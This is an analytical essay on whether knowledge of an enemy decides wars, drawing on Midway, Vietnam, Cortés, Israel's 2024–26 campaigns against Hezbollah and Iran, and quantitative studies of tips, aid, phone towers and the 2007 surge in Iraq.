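Joseph Rochefort ran the US Navy's codebreaking station in Hawaii, whose staff could read parts of the main Japanese naval code by the spring of 1942. They expected an attack on a place the Japanese called "AF", which Rochefort took to be Midway. Officials in Washington doubted this and, according to the US Navy's account, read "AF" as a label for a communications station. Rochefort's side settled the argument by having the garrison on Midway falsely report, in an unencrypted radio message, that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported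 that AF was short of water.

The intelligence officer Edwin Layton then gave Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, a forecast of the date, time, bearing and distance at which American search planes would find the Japanese carriers. Nimitz later told Layton that the forecast had been off by five miles, five degrees and five minutes.

Nimitz could act on what he knew. Two of his three available carriers were in the South Pacific in mid-May, and he called them back. The third, *Yorktown*, had been damaged in an earlier battle and might have spent months in dock, but he knew how little time he had and gave the repair crews about three days. The Japanese brought four carriers with roughly 250 aircraft. The Americans had about 230 aircraft on their carriers and more than a hundred on the island. Japan had many more warships, but Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had sent some towards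 Alaska and kept his battleships hundreds of miles behind, so the two sides were fairly even where they fought.

The National Security Agency's history of this codebreaking, by Parker, is titled *A Priceless Advantage*, which seems a fair description of its role in getting the American carriers into position. But codebreaking didn't win the battle on its own. The first American attacks did almost no damage, and 35 of the 41 torpedo bombers the carriers launched never came back. A group of dive-bombers from *Enterprise* found empty sea where they expected the Japanese. They were low on fuel when their leader noticed a lone destroyer hurrying north, guessed that it was rejoining the fleet, and followed it. His planes arrived at almost the same moment as *Yorktown*'s, while the Japanese fighters were busy elsewhere. Three Japanese carriers were soon burning, and the fourth sank after an attack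 that afternoon.

Raymond Carr, a historian who reviewed John Keegan's account of the battle, thinks either side could have won. The Ultra decrypts and Rochefort's may therefore have been about equally good, and luck may have determined at both islands whether they looked decisive.

But the forces also differed. Nimitz was like the defender with one guard and two sites, because he had enough carriers for one battle and could move them. Freyberg had to hold three airfields, a harbour and a long coast with men who could hardly move in daylight.

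### Keegan and his critics

Keegan, a British military historian, used both battles in *Intelligence in War* (2003) to argue that people overrate foreknowledge. A review of the book in the CIA's journal quotes his conclusion that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". He accepted that a commander without intelligence strikes in the dark, but considered intelligence one factor among several, and usually not the most important.

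Keegan rightly warns against thinking that a stolen plan wins wars, and Crete is good evidence for this. His ranking of force above intelligence is hard to assess, because every battle ends in a fight and so force always "counts". Nimitz had the same carriers with or without the decrypts. To find out how much the decrypts helped, we would have to compare what those carriers achieved with what they would have achieved had they stayed in the South Pacific. Keegan's thesis doesn't answer that question. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution found the book's arguments, taken together, "not convincing".

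In the Los Angeles Times' *A fight between spies and might*, Edward Luttwak, a strategist and military historian, calls the argument in Keegan's chapter on the war against German submarines "stretched beyond reason". A submarine captain could easily sink merchant ships once he had found them, but finding them was hard because he had no aircraft to search the ocean. A side that learned where the submarines were waiting could therefore save ships without fighting, by steering its convoys round them. Luttwak also credits the decrypts at Midway with offsetting the American navy's weakness after Pearl Harbor.

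Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years, though he never thought it had won the war by itself.

The submarine war contains something close to an experiment. In February 1942 the German navy changed the submarines' Enigma machines, and Bletchley could hardly read their messages until December. Allied shipping losses rose steeply, but the loss of the decrypts explains only some of the increase, and nobody can say exactly how much. The United States had just entered the war, and merchant ships were sailing alone and brightly lit along the American coast, where submarine captains could find them without any help.

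The decrypts helped most at Midway, but even that battle shortened the war rather than deciding it, according to Carr, who notes that Yamamoto himself expected American industrial power to win in the end. American shipyards completed more than a dozen large carriers before Japan surrendered. Shortening the war by a year would still have saved a great many lives.

### What Washington knew about Vietnam

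The United States lost in Vietnam after collecting perhaps more data on its opponent than any earlier power had. It wanted to keep South Vietnam from falling under communist rule, but North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. During the war, officials had three large sources of information, which provided mixed evidence.

Intelligence estimates of the Vietnam War were mostly gloomy. In April 1965, as American ground troops were beginning to go on the offensive, John McCone, the director of the CIA, warned President Lyndon Johnson against sinking into "a military effort that we cannot win". McCone thought ground troops would fail without much heavier bombing, but he did not want the United States to withdraw. In August 1966 the CIA gave the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, a long study, *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*, which judged that the programs then planned were unlikely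 to break that will.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, interviewed prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist-led rebels in South Vietnam. Its teams recorded about 2,400 interviews between 1964 and 1968. The first researchers described disciplined people who believed they were fighting for their country's independence, and one official who heard this reportedly remarked that America had joined the losing side. Then Leon Gouré took over and concluded more optimistically that air power was wearing down the rebels' morale. Officials welcomed this. His colleague Konrad Kellen studied much of the same material and concluded that the enemy couldn't be coerced without unacceptable sacrifices. More interviews would hardly have settled the disagreement, since both men found support for their views in the ones they had.

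The third source was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967. Every month American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A, for secure, to E, with a separate letter for those the Viet Cong controlled, and a computer compiled the results. An adviser might have to grade dozens of hamlets while speaking little Vietnamese and reporting to superiors who hoped for progress. At the end of 1967 the system showed about two thirds of the population living in reasonably secure places. A few weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. By the early 1970s the share rated secure had risen above 90 per cent, which may have been roughly right for the villages. The South still fell to a regular army with tanks, an attack the system was not designed to predict.

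In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war, and Richard Betts, a theorist of warning failure, argued that ignorance did not cause the American failure. They argued that successive presidents thought losing South Vietnam to communism would be intolerable, so at each crisis they did the least that would avoid defeat, mostly knowing that it was unlikely to bring victory. The book is subtitled *The System Worked* because the bureaucracy gave its leaders realistic assessments and carried out their decisions, even though the policy failed. Consistent with this account, McNamara told Johnson in December 1965 that the chance of a military solution was between one in three and one in two, and the escalation continued.

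If Gelb and Betts are right, better estimates would have made little difference, because a president who thinks defeat intolerable will send troops whether he expects stalemate or victory. A different view of the consequences of defeat might have changed his decision, but that view would have depended on knowledge of American voters and Asia as a whole, and only partly on knowledge of Hanoi.

The opposing case is that Washington badly misjudged how much North Vietnam would endure. The bombing campaign of 1965 was meant to increase pressure until Hanoi gave way, and General William Westmoreland's ground strategy depended on killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. Both plans assumed that North Vietnam had a breaking point the United States could reach. Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, said in 1971 that he had underestimated the persistence of the North Vietnamese,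 and McNamara, in *In Retrospect* (1995), blamed his colleagues' ignorance of the region's history and politics. Both men said this after the policy had failed, and it is easier to admit ignorance than to admit knowingly sending men into a stalemate. John Mueller partly defended the officials in 1980. He calculated that the communists had accepted losses that, relative to their population, few societies in modern history had borne, so most of the historical record supported expecting them to stop sooner.

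Documents from the time support Gelb and Betts on the prospects of victory and their critics on how much punishment Hanoi would take. Leaders had seen warnings that they probably wouldn't win, but many of them seem to have thought Hanoi would settle for something after enough punishment. The CIA's 1966 study corrected this fairly well, but by then some 300,000 American troops were in Vietnam. Sun Tzu also advised knowing your own side, which people tend to forget. Rusk confessed to a second mistake of this kind, overestimating the American public's patience.

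Hanoi's leaders, who won the war, also misjudged the South. They planned the Tet Offensive expecting the South's cities to rise up and join it. The cities didn't, and the Viet Cong lost tens of thousands of fighters. The offensive still turned many Americans against the war. This helped North Vietnam, but it was not the planners' main aim, and they benefited only because they could keep fighting after a disaster.

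### Hezbollah's pagers

Israel, which had failed to act on Hamas's plan in 2023, had very detailed knowledge of another enemy, Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon. In September 2024 thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded at once. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had hidden explosives in them. ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, dates the idea to 2014. By Hezbollah's count, 30 of its fighters and 12 civilians died, two of them children, and over 3,500 people were hurt. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking its phones, so the plot exploited its leaders' thinking as well as their purchases. Ten days after the explosions, Israeli aircraft killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in his underground headquarters.

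Israel's cabinet had just added to its war aims the safe return of some 60,000 people who had left their homes near the Lebanese border. A ceasefire followed in November 2024, and many went back, but by the spring of 2026 Israel and Hezbollah were at war again. After another ceasefire, PBS News' *Months after ceasefire, Israel and Hezbollah battle over a strategic hill* (2026) described daily Israeli shelling and air strikes around a hill in southern Lebanon and repeated Hezbollah drone attacks on Israeli troops. In the same month, Israel's foreign ministry complained that Hezbollah was trying to rebuild its forces in the south, according to Naharnet's *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement* (2026). In mid-November the American ambassador was still urging Hezbollah to disarm "voluntarily", as Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’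 as Lebanon weighs security* (2026) reports.

Israel's gains in 2024 were large but temporary when measured by quiet on the border. They also affected its planning for Iran. Hezbollah's tens of thousands of missiles had long been a reason for Israel not to attack Iran, and ProPublica reports that Israeli planners saw an opportunity to attack once Hezbollah was weak.

### Bedrooms, bunkers and a mountain in Iran

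The Mossad had spent decades building a network in Iran. Its recruiters learned which Iranians had reasons to hate their government and what they needed, often medical treatment for a relative or a place at a foreign university. A government militia had arrested and tortured one recruit, whom ProPublica calls S.T., when he was a student. On 13 June 2025 he and about 70 other agents attacked air defences and missile launchers from inside the country. Israeli aircraft then bombed freely without losing a plane. They hit nuclear scientists in bedrooms that agents had identified. A fake message called senior commanders to a meeting in a bunker, where bombs killed 20 of them. Officials estimated that Israel destroyed around half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80 per cent of its launchers.

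These claims come from people describing their own best work, and they may overstate the spies' contribution relative to the pilots'. Still, an air force can't target a specific bedroom without intelligence identifying it.

Nearly everything Israel knew about the enrichment plant at Fordo, however, was of little use for destroying it until the United States intervened. Western and Israeli intelligence services had known of the plant for more than 15 years and had watched the traffic going in and out, but it lay nearly 300 feet inside a mountain, and only the United States had a bomb that might reach it. Israel considered sending commandos, but the Mossad's director, David Barnea, thought the idea far too risky. Israeli planners came to hope that President Donald Trump would join the attack, and on 22 June American bombers struck Fordo.

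On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, on a much larger scale than before. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Al Majalla's *Israel’s long penetration war pays off* argues that the most important thing about that morning was how deeply Israel had infiltrated the Iranian government.

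### What the war in Iran was for

Trump and his officials named several aims, and the list changed as the war went on. In *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*, Associated Press reporter Michelle Price (2026) compared these aims with the results in June and distinguished tactical successes from the president's strategic aims.

The allies had come closest to meeting the aims that bombing can achieve. American officials said that Iran had no real navy left and had lost most of its defence industry, and Trump said it had lost 82 per cent of its missiles. Iran could still fire some of the rest, and it attacked three Gulf states that week.

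Iran also still had about 970 pounds of enriched uranium, which experts believed lay beneath sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in 2025. Seizing it without Iran's consent would take a sizable force of American troops. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that by August experts thought the stock might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site* reports that in November Iran was refusing UN inspectors access to the underground site at Isfahan where much of the uranium probably lies. As at Fordo, the attackers have a good idea where the target is but no easy way to reach it.

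The war also created a new aim. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes, and reopening it became a main concern in the talks. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but negotiations then stalled. On 4 December 2026 Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. American forces were escorting ships out of the Gulf and blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. He had claimed victory three weeks earlier while admitting that the war wasn't over. The blockade may still force concessions, so this assessment is provisional.

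Israel's most ambitious aim was to bring down the Iranian government. Eyal (2026), in *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran*, describes a plan for a Kurdish invasion, mass protests and the installation of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president whom the Mossad had tried to recruit. The United States stopped the central operation. No uprising succeeded, and by November Iran had a new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, son of the late supreme leader (The Irish Times, *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue*, 2026). Malekafzali (2026), in *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making*, writes that none of the Mossad's promises about the war came true.

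That judgment may be too harsh. Eyal reports that on the eve of the attack, the Mossad told ministers the government would fall within "one to three years", a period that has not yet ended. The estimate was cautious, but one minister said that he and his colleagues had understood it to mean the government would fall much sooner.

*Understanding Iran before the next strategic failure* (Fard, 2026) argues roughly that Israel could locate Iran's generals but did not understand the country beyond its rulers. That may well be right, though Fard was writing with nine months of hindsight. The Mossad knew enough about Iranians to recruit scores of them for work that could get them executed. But knowing what would make one angry student pick up a weapon is perhaps a different skill from knowing what millions of people will do while foreign aircraft are bombing them. Because Washington called off the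 main operation, nobody can tell whether the plan rested on a wrong idea of Iran or would have worked with American help. In *What the Mossad’s Ahmadinejad Bet got right -- and wrong*, Kuperwasser (2026), a retired Israeli brigadier general, thinks the plan stumbled but that a better one could still succeed.

### Did Cortés understand the Aztecs?

Kokotajlo cited Hernán Cortés as a man who conquered an empire he knew little about. The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov had argued nearly the reverse in *The Conquest of America* (1982), claiming that Cortés won because he understood the Aztecs better than they understood him. Todorov pointed out that Cortés looked for interpreters before he looked for gold. Cortés also asked who paid tribute to whom, noticed the resentments, and staged what he wanted the Aztecs to see. The emperor Moctezuma, by contrast, consulted priests and omens. Todorov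 thought Aztec culture was better at communicating with the gods than with strangers.

Inga Clendinnen, a historian of the Aztecs and the Maya, answered him in her 1991 article *"Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty"*. She observed that much of the evidence for Cortés's exceptional insight comes from letters he wrote to his king to justify an unauthorized expedition. His actions show that he was often wrong. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he kept expecting its people to see that they had lost and surrender. They went on fighting and starving, and he ended up demolishing a city he had wanted to hand over intact. The Aztecs misread the Spaniards too. Their warriors won honour by taking captives, and at least once they seized Cortés and were dragging him away alive when his men rescued him. They could have killed him with a quick blow, so on this view he survived because of an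 Aztec custom rather than because he understood it.

Camilla Townsend disputed another part of Todorov's case. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she argued that the story of the Aztecs taking Cortés for a returning god first appeared decades after the conquest, and that no evidence from the time supports it. In her account, Moctezuma collected reports on the Spaniards, understood the danger fairly well and judged it sensibly. She attributed the Aztecs' defeat to the Spaniards' steel, horses and ships, and their ability to send for more of each.

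Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés was exceptional. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he shows that finding an interpreter, recruiting local allies and seizing the ruler were standard practice among Spaniards who had spent a generation in the Caribbean. His *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) questions whether Cortés controlled the empire during his first months in the capital. That weakens Kokotajlo's answer to the smallpox objection, which relies on Cortés having had that control. If Restall is right, the evidence for it comes mostly from Cortés himself.

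Cortés learned most of what he knew about the Aztecs through other people. The most important was Malintzin, a young woman whose first language was Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. She had been enslaved among the Maya, and in 1519 a defeated Maya town gave her to the Spaniards. At first she translated Nahuatl into Maya, and a Spaniard who had lived for years as a castaway translated the Maya into Spanish. She soon learned Spanish and translated alone. She also knew the indirect courtly speech of Aztec nobles, in which a polite phrase might mean its opposite. Without her, Cortés would have had to negotiate mostly by gesture.

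The Tlaxcalans, an independent people whose territory the Aztecs had surrounded, supplied much of the rest of what Cortés knew about the Aztecs. They fought the Spaniards for some weeks and then joined them, bringing guides, food and long experience of Aztec politics and warfare. In October 1519 the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans killed thousands of people in the city of Cholula. Spanish accounts say that Malintzin had learned of a planned ambush there from a local noblewoman. But Cholula had recently left its alliance with Tlaxcala to side with the Aztecs, and some historians suspect that the Tlaxcalans encouraged the fear of an ambush, or invented it, to get revenge. If so, Cortés acted on a report that his informants had shaped for their own purposes.

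Todorov's strong claim fails under this criticism because it depends on Cortés's letters and on a story that developed later. A weaker claim still holds, which is that the Spaniards quickly learned who hated whom and the Aztecs never managed to turn those hatreds against the Spaniards. But the people who supplied this knowledge also supplied tens of thousands of soldiers at the same time, so no historian can say how Cortés would have done with the Tlaxcalans' information but without their army.

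### What else the winners had

| Case | Who knew what | What else decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crete, 1941 | The British knew most of the German plan; the Germans badly underestimated the garrison | German control of the air and a captured runway | Germany took the island |
| Midway, 1942 | The Americans knew when and where Japan would strike | Three carriers that could get there in time, and luck | American victory |
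| Vietnam, 1965–75 | Washington had realistic estimates of its chances but misjudged Hanoi's endurance | Hanoi's willingness to go on for longer, with Soviet and Chinese aid | North Vietnam reached its aim |
| Hezbollah and Iran, 2024–26 | Israel knew where leaders and weapons were | Air power, and American bombs for deep targets | Great tactical success; main aims unmet in December 2026 |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Disputed; Cortés relied on Malintzin and his allies | Native armies, steel, horses and smallpox | The Aztec empire fell |

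The cases in the table suggest that knowing where an enemy is or what it plans brings quick results when a side already has weapons that can reach the target. This knowledge helped much less at Fordo and Isfahan, where the side that had it lacked the necessary weapons or troops. Knowledge of how a society thinks is harder to classify. It helped the Mossad recruit agents and Cortés find allies, both ways of acquiring force, but no one in the table used it to make an enemy government give up.

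The five cases that fit this pattern would also fit many others. Even if only six yes-or-no factors mattered (good knowledge, correct interpretation, local superiority, mobility, allies and luck), they could combine in 64 ways, and five wars can show at most five of them. Crete and Midway are comparable only in that both defenders had decrypts. Crete was fought for an island's airfields and Midway between fleets, so any of a dozen differences might explain the results.

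The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Writers remember Midway, where codebreaking worked, and Crete, where it strikingly failed, but they rarely write about a decrypt that slightly improved the result of an unremarkable battle. Intelligence agencies also keep some of their best successes secret for decades. Britain didn't officially admit to Ultra until the 1970s, so a historian writing in 1960 about European battles that codebreaking helped win would have given the generals credit that belonged to codebreakers.

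The British knew of the German attack on Crete in advance and still lost the island to an enemy without comparable foreknowledge. This one case is enough to show that foreknowledge neither guarantees victory nor is required for it. To estimate how often knowledge changes the outcome, researchers would have to collect a set of wars or battles without first looking at who won.

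## Statistical studies of local knowledge in civil wars

Civil wars give researchers many more cases to compare than famous battles do. One war can include a hundred districts and well over a hundred thousand recorded attacks, and researchers can choose which cases to include before looking at who did well. Some of this research provides the best evidence that lack of knowledge can be what limits a side that has plenty of everything else.

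American troops in Iraq could defeat almost any group of insurgents they could find, but they often couldn't tell insurgents from civilians. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, point to Anbar, the almost entirely Sunni province west of Baghdad. For years its residents knew who the insurgents were but lacked the will or the weapons to resist them. The Americans had the weapons but lacked information that civilians could supply about who and where the insurgents were and what they planned.

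### A model of tips and troops

The model has three players: a government, a rebel group, and a community that knows who the rebels are.

1. The community leans towards the rebels by some amount, n, which it knows and the others can only guess.
2. The government decides how much to provide in services such as water or policing, g, and how much military effort to make, m. At the same time, the rebels decide how much violence to attempt, v.
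3. The community sees all this and decides how much information to share, i, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
4. The government or the rebels end up controlling the area. Under the government, rebel attacks fail and people get the services. Under the rebels, the attacks succeed, people suffer from them, and the services stop.

The probability that the government ends up in control is

P = h(m) × i

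where h(m) is the army's chance of success if it knows everything the community knows. It is 0 with no military effort and approaches 1 as effort increases.

The community's payoff is g − n under government control and −v under rebel control. So people share everything they know if g + v is greater than n, and otherwise they share nothing. Services therefore encourage people to inform, and so does rebel violence, which gives the rebels a reason to limit it. The government in this model doesn't care about the community's welfare, but it still repairs the water supply to get information.

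Suppose an army with full information would succeed nine times in ten, but the chance that people will talk is only one in ten. The government's chance of control is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. A perfect army would raise it only to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance that people talk would raise it to 18, so information is the binding constraint. If the army is weak (0.1) and people are eager to talk (0.9), the chance of control is again 9 per cent, but now doubling the army's strength would raise it to 18.

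The model assumes that force and information are complements, because its formula multiplies one by the other. It therefore can't be evidence that they are complements in real wars.

### Small aid projects in Iraq

If the theory is right, useful services should reduce attacks. Berman and colleagues tested this with half-yearly data on Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. The data covered 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces and nearly 30,000 local projects, on which the US military spent about $3.1 billion.

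The researchers compared changes in spending with changes in violence within each district and found that an extra dollar per resident was associated with about 1.1 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, against an average of 58.6. Districts that received more money did have more attacks, but commanders spent most where they expected trouble, so that pattern doesn't show that the money did harm.

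The effect appeared only from 2007, when American units moved out of their large bases and into neighbourhoods. Projects costing $50,000 or less, which officers in the field could approve more freely, reduced attacks several times as much per dollar as larger ones. Both results fit the idea that aid works better when the people spending it know what a community wants. The other nine tenths of reconstruction spending had no such effect.

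The study's main weakness is that it has no count of tips. Projects could also have reduced attacks by providing jobs or winning over local leaders. Berman and colleagues found that districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks, which counts against the jobs explanation, but they accept that they can't rule out every other explanation. They also had no direct measure of what soldiers were doing in each district. The results held up when they left out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went in 2007. But an officer who patrolled a market on foot every day may also have been the one who got its drains repaired, so the patrols may have reduced attacks rather than the repairs.

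Later evidence fills part of this gap by showing that civilians adjust how much they tell soldiers and that the information helps. Coalition forces in Iraq received fewer tips after they killed civilians and more after insurgents did, according to declassified records. *Information Operations Increase Civilian Security Cooperation* (2022), by Konstantin Sonin and Austin Wright, compares places in Afghanistan that a government information campaign reached with places it did not. Civilians cooperated more where the campaign reached them, and troops neutralized more bombs there. These were tactical successes, however, and they did not prevent the fall of the Afghan government.

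### Mobile phones in Iraq and in Africa

Mobile phones let people report bombs without meeting a soldier, but they also let insurgents coordinate ambushes and set off bombs. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, tested which effect was larger in Iraq, using data on 2,416 cell tower sites built between 2004 and 2009.

In the 63 districts where the phone company operated, attacks fell after new towers went up. The study also compared violence around each tower in the 120 days before and after the company switched it on. Some towers brought a signal to places that had none, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Violence fell only around towers that brought substantial new coverage, by about 40 per cent of the average level in such areas. It should have fallen around both kinds if the company had simply been good at predicting where violence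 was about to fall. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is cheap for a military measure.

The company didn't place its towers at random, but disputes over who owned a site often decided when it could build, and the timing wasn't consistently related to earlier violence. A bigger problem is that the data don't show why attacks fell. American forces could also listen to insurgents' calls and track their phones. Shapiro and Weidmann argue that interception would mostly lead to commanders who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce attacks across a district but not especially around a new tower. They found reductions at both levels and concluded that tips mattered. Their inference is reasonable but indirect, because an intercepted call can also lead soldiers to someone burying a bomb near a new tower.

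The study also approximated each tower's coverage as a circle with a radius of 4 kilometres in towns and 12 in the countryside. In *Cell Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, Gonzalez (2020) developed a more precise method for Afghanistan by modelling how radio waves travel over the terrain.

Oddly, Iraqi insurgents wanted the phone towers. They spared the phone network when they attacked water and electricity, and threatened companies that were slow to extend it. The Taliban, by contrast, destroyed towers and ordered companies to switch them off at night. The Iraqi insurgents may have misjudged their own interests, or their leaders may have valued phones for reasons other than their effect on the number of attacks. Good Authority, a political science site, mentions one such reason, which is that leaders could use phones to monitor their own men.

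In Africa, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) found the opposite. They divided the continent into squares 55 kilometres across. According to Shapiro and Weidmann, new mobile phone coverage was associated with a rise of 0.5 to 1 percentage point in the chance of a recorded conflict event in a square the following year.

Part of the difference between the African and Iraqi results may come from how people recorded violence. The African data relied heavily on news reports, and reporters are more likely to hear about violence in places with phones. They also tend to locate an event by the nearest large town, which is where phone companies build first. The Iraqi data came from soldiers' own reports of attacks, which didn't depend on whether civilians had a signal. Shapiro and Weidmann calculated that the reporting bias would have to be very large to account for the whole African result,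 so the bias probably exaggerates a real increase in violence.

The rest may come from differences in military force. Many African governments have no troops near enough to act on a tip. In the model, h(m) is then close to zero, so more information adds almost nothing, while the rebels still gain from better coordination. The same towers could therefore help a strong government and hurt a weak one. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* likewise explains the differences between wars by these competing effects.

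That explanation fits both results, but researchers proposed it after seeing them. A fairer test would be to sort African governments by military strength in advance, then check whether phones reduce violence under the strong ones.

### Who searched the village in Chechnya

During the second Chechen war, Russian forces and Chechens who had sided with Moscow regularly "swept" villages, sealing them off and searching for rebels. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) matched villages that Chechens swept between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that only Russians swept. Rebel attacks fell by about 40 per cent after the Chechen sweeps, relative to the Russian ones.

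This comparison is useful because the war, the government and the type of operation were the same. Its main weakness is that commanders chose where to send each unit. They may have sent Chechen units to villages that differed in ways the matching missed, such as villages where the soldiers already had relatives willing to talk.

Chechen soldiers knew the families and could pick out rebels more easily. According to Good Authority's summary of the study, they could also make threats that villagers believed, including threats to kidnap and torture a suspect's relatives. Such threats also depend on local knowledge, because the soldiers have to know who the relatives are. A Russian officer with a perfect list of names would have had much of the Chechens' knowledge but perhaps not their credibility. Nobody tried giving Russian officers such a list, so the 40 per cent is an estimate of the combined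 effect of knowledge and credibility.

Many of the Chechen soldiers had also been rebels. Each one who changed sides gave Moscow another fighter as well as his knowledge, and left the rebels with one fewer. Russia kept Chechnya by handing power to the Kadyrovs, a family that had also changed sides and had its own armed men. This was a strategic success by Moscow's standard, but it too combined knowledge with force.

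### Why violence fell in Iraq in 2007

In May 2007, 126 American soldiers and more than 1,700 civilians died in Iraq. In December, 23 American soldiers and about 500 civilians died. By then President George W. Bush had sent about 30,000 extra troops (the "surge"), and their commander, David Petraeus, had spread them among the population in small bases. Meanwhile, many Sunni tribesmen and insurgents had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, a change known as the Awakening. Many of them joined the Sons of Iraq, neighbourhood guards whom the Americans paid about $300 a month each.

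Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012), in *Testing the Surge*, argue that the two developments reinforced each other and that neither would have been enough alone. They used the same military records of violence as the studies of aid and phones, and interviews with 70 Coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts that accounted for 90 per cent of the violence recorded in 2006.

They first considered the claim that the killing stopped because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived side by side. Much of the violence was in Anbar, where there were hardly any Shiites for Sunnis to separate from. In Baghdad, Shiite militias that had emptied a mixed neighbourhood of Sunnis then attacked the Sunni neighbourhood next to it. By mid-2007 they had taken perhaps half of the city's Sunni centre, and the separation does not explain why they stopped there.

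To find out whether two factors are complements, you need to see what each does alone. For an Awakening without a surge, Biddle and colleagues found four earlier attempts:

- In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered to fight al-Qaeda. The Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to work with it, and the alliance collapsed when al-Qaeda struck back.
- In 2005 tribesmen near the Syrian border formed the Hamza Brigade, which al-Qaeda drove out of its home town by September.
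- That autumn, Special Forces recruited the Desert Protectors. About a third of them resigned when the Coalition insisted that they serve away from home.
- The Anbar People's Council, formed late in 2005, had wider support than the tribe that later started the Awakening. By the end of January al-Qaeda had killed almost half of its founding elders, and the council disbanded.

These men knew the insurgents at least as well as the later Sons of Iraq did, and some had been insurgents. The researchers judge that in at least three of the four cases they failed because they couldn't survive the counter-attack. This is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that good local knowledge achieves little without force to protect the people who have it.

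The evidence on a surge without an Awakening is less clear. A Belfer Center policy brief on the study says that before the local Sunnis changed sides, American troops were making headway in some areas, but slowly and with heavy losses. If so, force had some effect without inside help, whereas in the model it has none without information. Biddle and colleagues think that without the Awakening, violence would have stayed very high until after the surge had ended and American voters had lost patience.

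Critics have disputed both parts of the argument. In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis re-examined the military's records and concluded that violence had generally peaked before the surge and that several other trends contributed to the decline. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) objects that the article wrongly describes the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory. Others replied that the article gives the Sons of Iraq too much credit.

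The objection about timing has some merit. Biddle and colleagues themselves report that violence in Sunni areas began to fall eight months earlier than in mixed ones, so the surge can't have started the decline there. They answer that the great majority of the Sons of Iraq joined after April 2007, when the extra troops could protect them. That would explain why this Awakening spread when the earlier ones hadn't. Still, four failures and one success are a small sample, and al-Qaeda had two more years to make enemies before the successful attempt.

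Even if the two factors were complements, the Awakening supplied much more than knowledge. The Sons of Iraq told American troops who the remaining insurgents were, but they also guarded checkpoints, and many of them had until recently been shooting at Americans. A district could have become quieter just because these men stopped shooting. The Belfer Center brief warns against concluding that the Americans had won Iraqis over, and calls American firepower the crucial contribution.

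The three studies of Iraq are also not independent of one another. Jacob Shapiro is an author of all three, and they use the same collection of military reports, so an error in those reports could affect every result.

The fall in violence lasted for several years, but it didn't settle the war. The Iraqi government was slow to give the Sons of Iraq the jobs it had promised and arrested some of their leaders. In 2014, less than three years after the last American combat troops left, al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor, Islamic State, captured Mosul and much of Anbar. Attack counts can mislead in the short run too. An area may be quiet because the government controls it, because the rebels control it so firmly that they have nobody to attack, or because the rebels are waiting for the troops to leave.

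### Mechanized armies and lost wars

Lyall and Wilson (2009) avoided this problem in *Rage Against the Machines* by looking at how wars ended. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and counted a win for the state only if the state destroyed the rebel organization or ended the war without political concessions. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards.

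Lyall and Wilson argue that armies stopped needing to talk to local people. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole their food locally, and in doing so learned the local languages, who was feuding and who might collaborate. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, needs many of its soldiers to run and maintain vehicles, and lives on isolated bases. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation".

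"Rage Against the Machines" measures mechanization in 167 wars since 1918 by dividing the number of soldiers in the state's army by its number of armoured vehicles a year before the fighting began. Moving from the least to the most mechanized quarter of armies was associated with a 50 per cent fall in the expected probability of victory, although the margin of error runs from 7 to 89 per cent. The association remained after controlling for the decade, the region, foreign support for the rebels and whether the state was an occupier. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 out of 32, while the others won 41 out of 103. The helicopter figures are weaker evidence, since a state that is struggling may well send more helicopters.

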